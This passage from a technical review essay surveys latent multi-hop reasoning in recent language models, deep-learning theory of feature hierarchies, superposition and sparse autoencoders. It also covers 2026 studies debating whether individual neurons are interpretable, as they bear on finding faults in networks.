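Most of these experiments used models that were small or already old by late 2026. Tests on larger systems suggest that models have become much better at combining facts without writing out the steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, and required them to answer immediately, without written reasoning. GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% of these two-step questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. On three-step questions, they scored 3.9% and 34%. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions.

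GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can do more multi-hop reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* compared the two on 24 informal prompts. One question started with Belgrade, moved to the inventor its airport is named after, and asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the question identified Belgrade only by its position on the Danube, Astra's accuracy fell to 70% and Sol's to 0%. When it also described the Danube as the longest river through Einstein's birthplace, without naming the town, Astra's fell to 20%. We would expect this pattern if each additional step used up some of a limited capacity. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* also reports much better results for Astra on tasks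 that require sequential reasoning.

Depth limits such chains, at least in small models. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained models from scratch on two-, three- and four-step questions and found that the number of layers required grew linearly with the number of steps.

One possible reason for Astra's improvement is a looped design, in which text passes through the same layers more than once. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says AI safety experts feared that wider use of the technique would eventually make models' reasoning unreadable. Raschka, a machine-learning author, replies that reusing layers adds hidden computation before each token, just as ordinary layers do. According to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the computational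 depth of current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Subramani suspects that looping still helps because it gives a model several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. The tests can't separate this effect from other differences between the models.

Looping, or running the same layer more than once, would change what it means to locate a fault by layer. A bad weight in a repeated layer is stored in one place but acts at several points in the computation. The error from the first pass feeds into the second, and removing the layer to test it removes all the passes together.

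Another new design changes the residual stream itself. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes Attention Residuals, a method from the Chinese laboratory behind the Kimi models, which replaces the plain sum of earlier updates with a weighted one:

a_ℓ = Σ α_{ℓ,i} vᵢ

Here vᵢ is the output of earlier layer i, and the weights α_{ℓ,i} add up to 1. Each layer has its own weights, which also vary from token to token. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes an 80-billion-parameter model, tests a version that needs fewer computing resources because it groups layers into blocks. In models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, this version improved scores on English school mathematics problems by 4.9 points.

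With such weights, a faulty layer no longer affects all its successors equally. One later layer might give the faulty layer's output a weight of 0.5 and another 0.01, and both weights could change with the next token. The failure would then appear on some inputs and not others. But an engineer could read the weights for a failed input to see which earlier layers each later layer drew on, which a plain sum does not record.

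## Why does training produce a hierarchy of features?

The image classifiers described above learned edges, parts and objects from pictures and class labels alone, and the labels did not specify which features belonged in which layer. A theory of feature hierarchies therefore has to explain how such training can produce one. The explanation also matters for finding faults, because an engineer can call a feature in an early layer wrong only if something determines what it should have been.

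### What depth makes cheap

Some functions need far fewer neurons when a network has many layers. The standard example is the tent map, which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x reaches 1. Two ReLU neurons can compute it. Passing the result through another copy doubles the number of peaks, so ten copies in a row, with 20 neurons in total, produce 512 peaks. A network with one hidden layer can bend its output only once per ReLU neuron, so it would need 1,023 neurons to compute the same function. Telgarsky (2016) proved a more general result in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*. For every k, there is a function that a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 neurons computes exactly, but that every ReLU network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ neurons approximates with an average error of at least 1/64. For k = 20, the deep network has 24,012 neurons, while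 a 20-layer network with a million neurons still has at least that error.

*Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) compares this theorem to older results about logic circuits, in which flattening a deep circuit can make it exponentially larger. But the theorem covers only specially constructed functions, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, and it concerns what a network can represent. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every weight a little to reduce the error on the examples. Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods*, point out that a compact representation of a function doesn't explain why a network could learn it from a feasible number of examples.

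### An artificial world with a known hierarchy

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduces a family of classification tasks called the Random Hierarchy Model. Each example is generated from one of n_c class labels in L levels. A rule replaces the label with s high-level symbols, then a rule replaces each of those with s lower-level symbols, and so on. Every symbol has m rules, and the generator picks one at random each time. The m strings that can replace the same symbol are called synonyms. No string can come from two different symbols, so the input always determines the label. The network sees only the bottom row of symbols and the label.

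By analogy, the label "dog" might produce a head and a body, the head might produce eyes and a snout, and several arrangements of edges might all count as an eye.

One task Cagnetta and colleagues used has m = 8, n_c = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, with eight possible symbols at each level. Each input has 2³ = 8 symbols. Generating one takes seven choices of rule (one for the label, two at the next level and four at the last), so each class has 8⁷ inputs and the eight classes together have 8⁸, or 16,777,216. But the task has only 192 rules, because each of the three levels has eight symbols with eight rules each.

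Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks on many such tasks and counted a task as learned when the error on new inputs fell below a tenth of the error from guessing. Here that means below 8.75%. Convolutional networks with L + 1 layers needed about

P* ≃ n_c · mᴸ

examples. For this task the formula gives 8 × 8³ = 4,096, about 0.02% of all possible inputs. It is an approximation that improves as m grows. Two-layer networks, by contrast, needed a number of examples proportional to the total number of possible inputs.

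### How labels reveal synonyms

A network can solve the task by recognising synonyms. If it replaces each pair of input symbols with the symbol that produced it, the eight input symbols become four, then two, then the label. This is difficult to learn because the training data don't contain the intermediate symbols.

The labels provide indirect evidence about which pairs are synonyms, meaning that they come from the same hidden symbol. Suppose that "ab" and "cd" both come from a hidden symbol P, while "ac" comes from Q. The choice between "ab" and "cd" does not depend on the label, so an input that begins with "ab" is as likely to belong to any given class as one that begins with "cd". If 17% of the inputs that begin with "ab" belong to class 1, so do 17% of those that begin with "cd". The figure for "ac" might be 8%. Pairs with the same percentages for every class are probably synonyms.

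In a small sample, chance obscures these percentages. With 4,096 examples, each of the 64 possible pairs begins about 64 inputs, or about eight per class. A count of eight typically varies by √8, or about 2.8, which is 35% of the count. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate the true differences between pairs in the same way. If v is the number of symbols at each level, the two quantities are

signal ≈ √(m·v / mᴸ), noise ≈ √(n_c·m·v / P)

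With these numbers, the signal is √(64/512), also 35%, so the differences between pairs begin to stand out from the noise at about 4,096 examples. Setting signal equal to noise gives P = n_c·mᴸ, which matches the number of examples the trained networks needed. Each additional level weakens the signal by a factor of √m and so multiplies the required number of examples by m.

Gradient descent can use these statistics without any instruction to count pairs. Cagnetta and colleagues analysed a small network that sees only the first pair, with a separate input for each possible pair. Each hidden neuron has a random output weight a_α for each class α. After one step of training, the neuron's response to pair μ changes in proportion to

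Δ(μ) = Σ_α a_α · [N(μ, α) − N(μ)/n_c] / P

where N(μ, α) is the number of examples in class α that begin with μ, and N(μ) is the number in all classes. With enough data, synonyms have nearly the same counts, so the neuron responds to them in nearly the same way.

Fully trained networks also learned to treat synonyms alike. The researchers swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much each layer's activations changed, compared with the change between two unrelated inputs. From layer 2 onwards, swapping the lowest-level synonyms made little difference. From layer 3 onwards, swapping synonyms one level up also made little difference. In this artificial world, an engineer who knew the rules could use such swaps to test each layer separately, but photographs don't come with a list of rules.

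A hierarchy in the data is not enough for this kind of learning. When Cagnetta and colleagues kept the hierarchy but removed the correlations between low-level features and labels, deep networks did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. This was particularly true when each level had more than two symbols. XOR, from the first section, is the smallest case of such a task, because knowing only one input doesn't help predict the output.

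### Proofs of hierarchical learning

*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deep convolutional network can learn the Random Hierarchy Model from about mᴸ examples, leaving out smaller factors. The method trains one layer at a time, starting with the layer closest to the input. That layer learns to predict the label from the first group of s symbols alone. It can't do this reliably, but its best prediction is a list of class probabilities that is the same for synonyms. A fixed random transformation then moves different lists far apart, so the next layer can treat them as distinct symbols and repeat the process one level up. Errors stay under control because raising the accuracy required of one layer only slightly raises the accuracy required of the layer below.

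The proof requires the label to correlate with the low-level features. It also requires each intermediate layer to receive a clean signal from the labels, so that training a lower layer on them doesn't make it fit patterns that belong to higher levels. Finally, the features must be weakly identifiable, meaning that a layer that fits the labels also acquires features that later layers can reuse. Ren and colleagues present these conditions as sufficient for hierarchical learning but not necessary.

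The reusable features need not be the original symbols. According to Ren and colleagues, inputs and labels generally do not contain enough information to recover the rules exactly, so the network learns substitutes. So even when the hierarchy is known, a working layer doesn't have a single correct set of activations.

The proof covers only the deep network. Ren and colleagues conjecture, based on experiments and informal arguments, that shallow networks need about m raised to the power sᴸ examples, or 16.8 million in the task above.

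Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, found a similar advantage for inputs made of continuous numbers. Their target function reduces d input numbers to d^ε intermediate numbers, where ε is less than 1, then combines those into a single number and converts it into the label. A three-layer network learns the first reduction from about d^(1+ε) examples and the combination from about d^(kε), where k is the degree of the polynomial involved. The number of examples needed for the last step hardly depends on d. For example, with ε = ½, k = 3 and 10,000 inputs, the target reduces the inputs to 100 numbers and then to one, and each of these two steps takes about a million examples to learn. A kernel method, which works with fixed features, needs about d², or 100 million, to learn even the simplest part of the target. These counts leave out constants and logarithmic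 factors. Tabanelli and colleagues predict an even larger advantage for a related target made of two quadratic steps, but the prediction rests partly on a conjecture about recovering the first layer.

### Which features come first?

A 2026 theory called Neural Low-Degree Filtering describes how each layer could select its features. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, score a candidate feature φ by the size of its squared activation's correlation with the label y:

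score(φ) = | average of y · φ(x)² |

Suppose y is +1 for animals and −1 for vehicles, with equal numbers of each. A feature whose squared activation averages 3 for animals and 1 for vehicles scores (3 − 1)/2 = 1, while one that averages 2 for both scores 0. Each layer keeps the features with the highest scores and expands them through a random nonlinear transformation, and the next layer searches the result. A feature becomes learnable once its true score exceeds the noise in the sample. On this account, depth helps when each stage makes the next useful feature detectable through a simple correlation. This is consistent with deep networks failing on the uncorrelated version of the Random Hierarchy Model.

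The researchers tested the theory on the task of separating animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Individual features appeared at close to the numbers of examples the theory predicted. In a convolutional version, the first layer learned filters for colour, contrast and edges, and deeper layers responded to more specific patterns. The method did as well as or better than ordinary gradient descent with little data or early in training, but gradient descent overtook it with more data and training time.

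Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery*, calculated the order in which features appear in a solvable model. A feature of strength a becomes detectable at about

n ≈ d^q / a²

examples, where q is the degree of the polynomial that computes it from the input. A feature half as strong therefore needs four times as many examples. Each feature appears fairly suddenly, but with many features of gradually decreasing strength, the overall error falls along a smooth curve.

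This suggests that some failures are not caused by a faulty component. If a network misclassifies an unusual animal because the feature it needed was too weak to learn from the available data, every neuron may be working as trained, and a search for a broken one will find nothing.

All these theories simplify the data or the training, as the table shows.

| Theory | Simplified data | Simplified training |
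|---|---|---|
| Cagnetta and colleagues | Random, unambiguous rules | Ordinary training in the experiments, but one step on one group of symbols in the analysis |
| Ren and colleagues | Unambiguous rules with a known group size s | One layer at a time, using only the first group, with fixed random nonlinearities |
| Dandi and colleagues, 2025 | Gaussian inputs and a planted hierarchy | Three layers, trained one at a time in the main proof |
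| Dandi and colleagues, 2026 | Planted hierarchy in the solvable example, real photographs in other tests | One layer at a time from tiny initial weights, using only correlations up to second order |
| Wortsman Zurich and colleagues | Gaussian inputs and a planted polynomial target | A matrix calculation in place of gradient descent |

The proofs mostly rely on training layers separately, whereas engineers usually train all the layers together. Simulations by Dandi and colleagues in 2025 suggested that joint training reduces the dimension of the problem in a similar way. But in the 2026 tests on photographs, joint training did not produce the clear succession of layers that appeared when the researchers trained them one by one.

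### How later layers correct earlier ones

Joint training can also do something that layer-by-layer training cannot. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, showed that training higher layers can improve the features in lower ones. They illustrate the problem with the target function

y = A + 0.1·(A + x₃²)², where A = x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴

Ideally, the lower part of the network would learn A, and the upper part would use A to compute the second term. But if the lower part trains alone, it tries to fit the whole target and absorbs some of the second term. It might learn this contaminated feature instead:

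B = (x₁² + √0.1·x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴

For the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1, the correct output is 0.1. The table gives the output for each feature, without the upper part and then with one that adds 0.1 times the square of the feature plus x₃².

| Lower feature | Output without upper part | Output with upper part |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.221 |

On this input, B gives the right output when the lower part works alone, but A gives it once the upper part is in place. As the upper part gradually learns the second term in joint training, the lower part has less of it to fit, so gradient descent can move the lower feature from B towards A.

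Allen-Zhu and Li proved that this correction happens in a class of deep networks. Let α_ℓ be the strength of layer ℓ's contribution to the target, with later layers contributing less. After the first ℓ layers have trained to an error of ε, the squared error in the features of an earlier layer j is at most proportional to

(α_{ℓ+1}² + ε²) / α_j²

Suppose that layers 2, 3 and 4 have strengths of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and that ε is negligible. When only layer 2 has been trained, its feature error is at most proportional to 0.1² = 0.01. Once layer 3 has also been trained, layer 2's error is at most proportional to 0.01² = 0.0001. The theorem guarantees the right features only up to a rotation, so the individual coordinates in the trained network need not match those in the target.

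These results also rely on strong assumptions. The networks square their inputs instead of applying ReLU and have connections that skip layers. They train with a modified form of gradient descent, and each layer must contribute much less to the target than the one before. Some real data roughly fit the last assumption. On CIFAR-10, a network with two hidden layers classified over 75% of images correctly, and increasing the depth from 7 to 8 raised accuracy by less than 1 percentage point.

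Allen-Zhu and Li found signs of backward correction in ordinary networks too. They trained only the first layer of AlexNet for 80 passes through the data, until its features stopped improving. Those features improved again when they trained all the layers together. In other image classifiers of moderate width, layer-by-layer training stopped raising accuracy after about three layers, and its final accuracy was well below that of joint training.

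Ren and colleagues explain that this is consistent with their proof because their clean-signal condition rules out the contamination that turned A into B, so training one layer at a time is enough. Without that condition, later layers may have to correct earlier ones. Joint training works better in real classifiers, which suggests that their label signals are not fully clean.

### What makes an early feature correct?

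Backward correction affects how faults can be found, although this is inferred from the theory and none of these researchers tested it. Layers that train together have no fixed interface, unlike the modules of ordinary software. An early feature is correct only relative to how the later layers use it, as A and B show.

A simpler network has the same property. Suppose the first layer multiplies its input by a, and the second multiplies the result by b. One trained network might have a = 2 and b = 3, and another a = 3 and b = 2. Both correctly compute 6x. But if an engineer replaces the first layer of the first network with the first layer of the second network, the result is 9x. The replacement layer works in its original network, and inspecting it alone would not reveal a defect. The co-adapted layers in the transfer experiments described earlier may reflect a more complicated version of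 this dependence.

The lack of a fixed interface matters less for damage that occurs after training. If a memory error changes one weight, an engineer can find the change by comparing the network with a saved copy. A fault acquired during training is harder to find, because no fault-free copy exists and the later layers may have adjusted to the fault. Correcting the early feature could then make the output worse, just as replacing B with A does in a network that has no upper part.

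## Is a concept held by one neuron or spread over many?

Whether an early feature is correct depends on the later layers that use it, so an engineer who suspects a fault needs to know which neurons carry the feature. The engineer can test a single neuron if it carries the feature alone, but testing neurons one at a time may reveal nothing if thousands share it. For several years, most interpretability researchers, who study how networks work internally, believed that language models spread their features across many neurons. In 2026 several studies challenged that belief, and critics replied within weeks.

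### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A well-known polysemantic neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2022) reported that some neurons in the models it had studied cleanly matched a single feature, but that this seemed rare in large language models. The leading explanation was the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents each feature as a direction across many neurons and fits in more features than it has neurons by letting the directions overlap slightly. Each neuron would then help represent many features, which may be unrelated.

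Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. Suppose a network has two neurons and two features. Feature A raises both neurons by 1, while feature B raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. Both neurons respond to both features, so both look polysemantic. But half the sum of the two activations gives A exactly, and half the difference gives B. The network has no more features than neurons, and the features don't interfere. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists this arrangement as one of three alternatives to superposition. The others are features represented nonlinearly and representations with no separate features.

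### The arithmetic of interference

Let each feature i have a direction vᵢ, a list of d numbers with a total length of 1. When several features are present with strengths aᵢ, the network's state is

x = Σ aᵢvᵢ

A later neuron can read feature j by taking the dot product of this state with vⱼ:

vⱼ · x = aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ)

The first term is the right answer and the rest is interference from other features. The interference would be 0 if all the directions were perpendicular, but d dimensions have room for only d perpendicular directions. Random directions typically overlap by about 1/√d, with either sign. In the 4,096-dimensional residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, the typical overlap is 1/64, or about 0.016.

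A space can hold many more directions than it has dimensions if small overlaps are allowed. By a standard bound, one can draw about 28,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions and expect at most one pair to overlap by more than 0.1. Raising the limit to 0.15 increases the number to about 10 billion.

The overlaps have random signs and partly cancel, so 100 active features of strength 1 add noise of about (√100)/64, or 0.16, to the readout. In this example, the later neuron treats a feature as present when its readout exceeds 0.5.

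| Active features | Typical noise | Absent features that wrongly appear present |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | Almost none |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.07% |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 16% |

If the network stores 100,000 features, a false-positive rate of 0.07% means that about 70 absent features will appear present alongside the 100 real ones. A trained network can make fewer errors than one that uses random directions, for example by reducing the overlap between features that often occur together. But superposition still works only when few features are active at once.

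Superposition would also make a broken neuron very hard to find. If 4,096 neurons stored features in random directions and 100 features were active, setting one neuron to 0 would typically change the readout of any feature by 0.24% of its full strength, so no feature would clearly fail.

The noise is one reason to doubt that superposition occurs everywhere in a network. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons, because the stream has a much greater need for compression. Among the neurons, the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. A wrong value could then be easy to recognise in the neuron that produced it but hard to recognise in the residual stream.

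### Sparse autoencoders

Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for people to understand. Researchers therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to find better units. It converts a list of activations x into a longer list of feature activations f, then tries to rebuild x from them:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), x̂ = Df + b

Training adjusts W, D, b and c so that x̂ is close to x while most entries of f are 0. Each column of D is the direction of one learned feature, which researchers label by looking at the texts that activate it. A transcoder works similarly but predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. Researchers used this kind of substitute for MLP layers to trace the steps from Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

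Autoencoders leave part of the network unexplained, because the reconstruction x̂ never exactly equals x. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing the residual stream at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually made a model predict text as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Many papers made this harder to see by reporting the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, on a linear scale. The loss gets harder to reduce as it falls, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0.

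The learned features have defects too. A feature may split into several narrower ones, or a specific feature may absorb part of a general one, so that a detector for words beginning with "s" does not respond to "snake". *Methodological disaster zone* also notes that autoencoders did worse than simple baselines on a benchmark called AxBench. For an engineer, the worst problem is probably the part the autoencoder fails to capture, because no labelled feature would point to a fault there.

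Some learned features may also be products of the training procedure. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting values. In the largest pair, with about a million features each, only 22,000 features had a close match in the other transcoder. The layer has 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately, and about half of those 22,000 features closely matched one of them.

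One test compared how transcoders and the original layer respond to small changes in their inputs, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The full transcoder scored about 0.3. The features that matched neurons scored the same on their own, while the remaining features scored about 0.05. The part of the transcoder that best reflected the original computation was therefore largely a copy of the original layer's neurons.

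### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether finding small circuits requires learned features. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of incomplete sentences, such as "The parents", which should continue with "are", and "The parent", which should continue with "is". They scored each neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between the two sentences by its estimated effect, per unit of activation, on the model's preference for the right verb. If a neuron's activation rises from 0.5 to 2.5 and each unit adds 0.1 to the preference, its score is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2.

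Researchers ranked a model's neurons on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four grammatical patterns, then kept the highest-scoring neurons and set all the others to their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly on new sentences. When they instead set those 200 to their averages and left the rest alone, the preference almost disappeared. Circuits built from autoencoder features needed about as many units.

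Autoencoders did better than neurons in earlier comparisons because of two technical choices. Researchers had often measured an MLP layer's output, in which every coordinate mixes contributions from many neurons. Measuring the neurons' own activations instead gave circuits about 100 times smaller. A more accurate way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoders.

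Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas question on a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions. Their method found 257 important neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found in Claude, including Texas and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations altered the model's answer for five of the six groups. Adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital for most of a set of 50 such questions.

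But the 23 neurons are only a selection from the circuit, and the other 234 also matter by the researchers' measure. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They suggest grouping related neurons and writing the descriptions automatically.

### What makes a neuron readable?

A circuit being small doesn't mean its neurons have clear meanings. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, made the stronger claim that they do. Cammarata counts each neuron as two "poles", one for positive activations and one for negative.

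The poles come from the gated neurons that most current language models use. Such a neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, g and u, and combines them as

a = SiLU(g) · u

SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to 0 when g is very negative. The first sum, g, therefore acts as a gate, and the second, u, determines the sign of the activation when the gate is open. With g = 4, the activation a is about 11.8 if u = 3 and −11.8 if u = −3. With g = −4, its size is only about 0.2 for either value of u. The neuron adds a·w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector, so positive and negative activations push the stream in opposite directions, and different kinds of input may produce them.

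Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job, often alongside smaller related jobs. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, by contrast, the median neuron in a small one-layer model that Anthropic studied scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure.

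Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one feature comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the trained network might think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

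The 90% figure depends on judgement. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so an auditor has to decide whether these responses are part of the same function and how weak a response to count. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the number as a rough guide.

The essay also reinterprets InceptionV1, the image classifier whose car detector seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. Cammarata, who helped find that circuit, now thinks that no later neuron uses the combination as a hidden car signal, and knows of no other published example. The essay attributes the messy neurons in the network's last layer to a design that made deep layers learn badly. With later improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret.

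Cammarata trained versions of this improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had neurons for broad categories, such as one for many kinds of car, where larger versions had several more specific neurons. This is evidence against superposition in this network, since with superposition the smaller versions should have combined unrelated features in the same neuron. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have far more to represent.

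### Strong and weak activations

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The neurons in each of its MLP layers are divided into groups called experts, and a small component called the router sends each token to only a few of them. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

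They also grouped each neuron's strong activations into "modes" by which earlier components caused them and which later components used them. Most neurons had one mode, or one that far outweighed the rest. To test whether these roles could be put into words, they had AI agents write a description of each neuron and gave it to another model. Using the descriptions, that model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text 95% of the time. Its token-by-token predictions of strong activations undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. It could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

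The 95% result is weaker than it sounds, because most random passages have nothing to do with a given neuron. The 73% result comes from a harder test, in which the description must predict how strongly the neuron fires. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic. One, for example, responds mainly to Colorado but occasionally to tornadoes.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same difference between strong and weak activations. They used an automated test of whether the examples that activate a neuron or a transcoder feature belong together. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on their strongest activations, but their scores fell noticeably more when the test included weaker ones.

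They also found that some concepts have no neuron of their own. For common two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best-matching neuron almost never did. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three polysemantic neurons in one layer rather than a neuron for red. So even a model with mostly clean neurons can spread some concepts over several neurons.

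### What a neuron adds to the stream

Researchers usually describe a neuron by the inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what each neuron contributes to the output. They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates how a small change at one layer affects the final output, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe it as a way of seeing which concepts are present partway through a model.

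One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to prompts about password cracking and about who wrote the Gospels. These topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely, for the program John the Ripper and for the fourth Gospel. An automatic description based on what activates the neuron didn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. A companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, uses the approach to audit fine-tuned models.

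The 1% figure does not estimate how many neurons are polysemantic. A neuron that adds "John" on one input and something unrelated on another would pass this test, because it never adds both at once. Cammarata's 90% and Shone and Dunlap's 1% therefore measure different properties, although both support the view that neurons are readable.

Facts were less concentrated. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

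### Do larger models need fewer neurons?

Tigges and colleagues took this measurement on one model. Later in November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated it on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model had 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The same happened in the other families of dense models, which have no separate experts.

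| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These numbers are compatible with the 200-neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found. Those circuits only had to reproduce a choice between two forms of a verb, with every other neuron held at its average. inneratom-ai required the model to predict ordinary text almost as well as before, with every other neuron set to 0. Zeroing also removes constant contributions that averages would preserve, which may raise the number of neurons needed.

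The group also recalculated the result for Goodfire's model. Tigges and colleagues had kept every neuron in the one expert that processes all tokens, and 320 of the 4,096 neurons (about 7.8%) in the other chosen experts. Including the first expert, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. If all the active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same limit. Most activations can be removed by either count, but fewer than the 7.8% figure implies.

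Another objection is that the router may make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert mostly computer code, even an unremarkable neuron in that expert will seem to specialise in code. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping of tokens with one from a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They concluded that much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from sorting the tokens. They had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

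Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, did include that model in a related test. They took samples of text from several domains, such as medicine and code, and selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most to each sample. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74% of their selected neurons, compared with 15 to 24% for samples from different domains.

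Some of this overlap comes from routing, because texts from the same domain tend to use the same experts. To estimate how much, Zhou and colleagues kept the number of neurons selected in each expert the same but chose them at random. For example, if two samples are each assigned 20 of an expert's 100 neurons at random, they should share 20 × 20/100 = 4 on average. The real overlap, averaged over each model, was 22 to 40 percentage points higher than random selection would give. Neurons within an expert therefore specialise, although a preference for medical text is much broader than a single concept.

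Goodfire's results may also depend on the choice of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether they would hold for gibberish, patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, or prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. This matters for dormant faults because a neuron's description could be accurate for ordinary text and the neuron could still malfunction on a rare input.

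### Readable neurons and concentrated behaviours

The dispute combines the question of whether each neuron has a clear meaning with the question of whether a behaviour depends on only a few neurons. The "say a capital" neuron has a clear meaning and can change an answer by itself. Shone and Dunlap's facts also involve neurons with clear meanings, but usually many of them. An engineer tracing a false fact might understand every neuron involved and still not find a single one that causes the error.

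A few neurons can also affect a model's answer without appearing to store the relevant fact. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports an example in a small Qwen model that answered two-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to 0 reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations barely varied between questions. The answer depended on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, which showed no sign of carrying information about any particular city.

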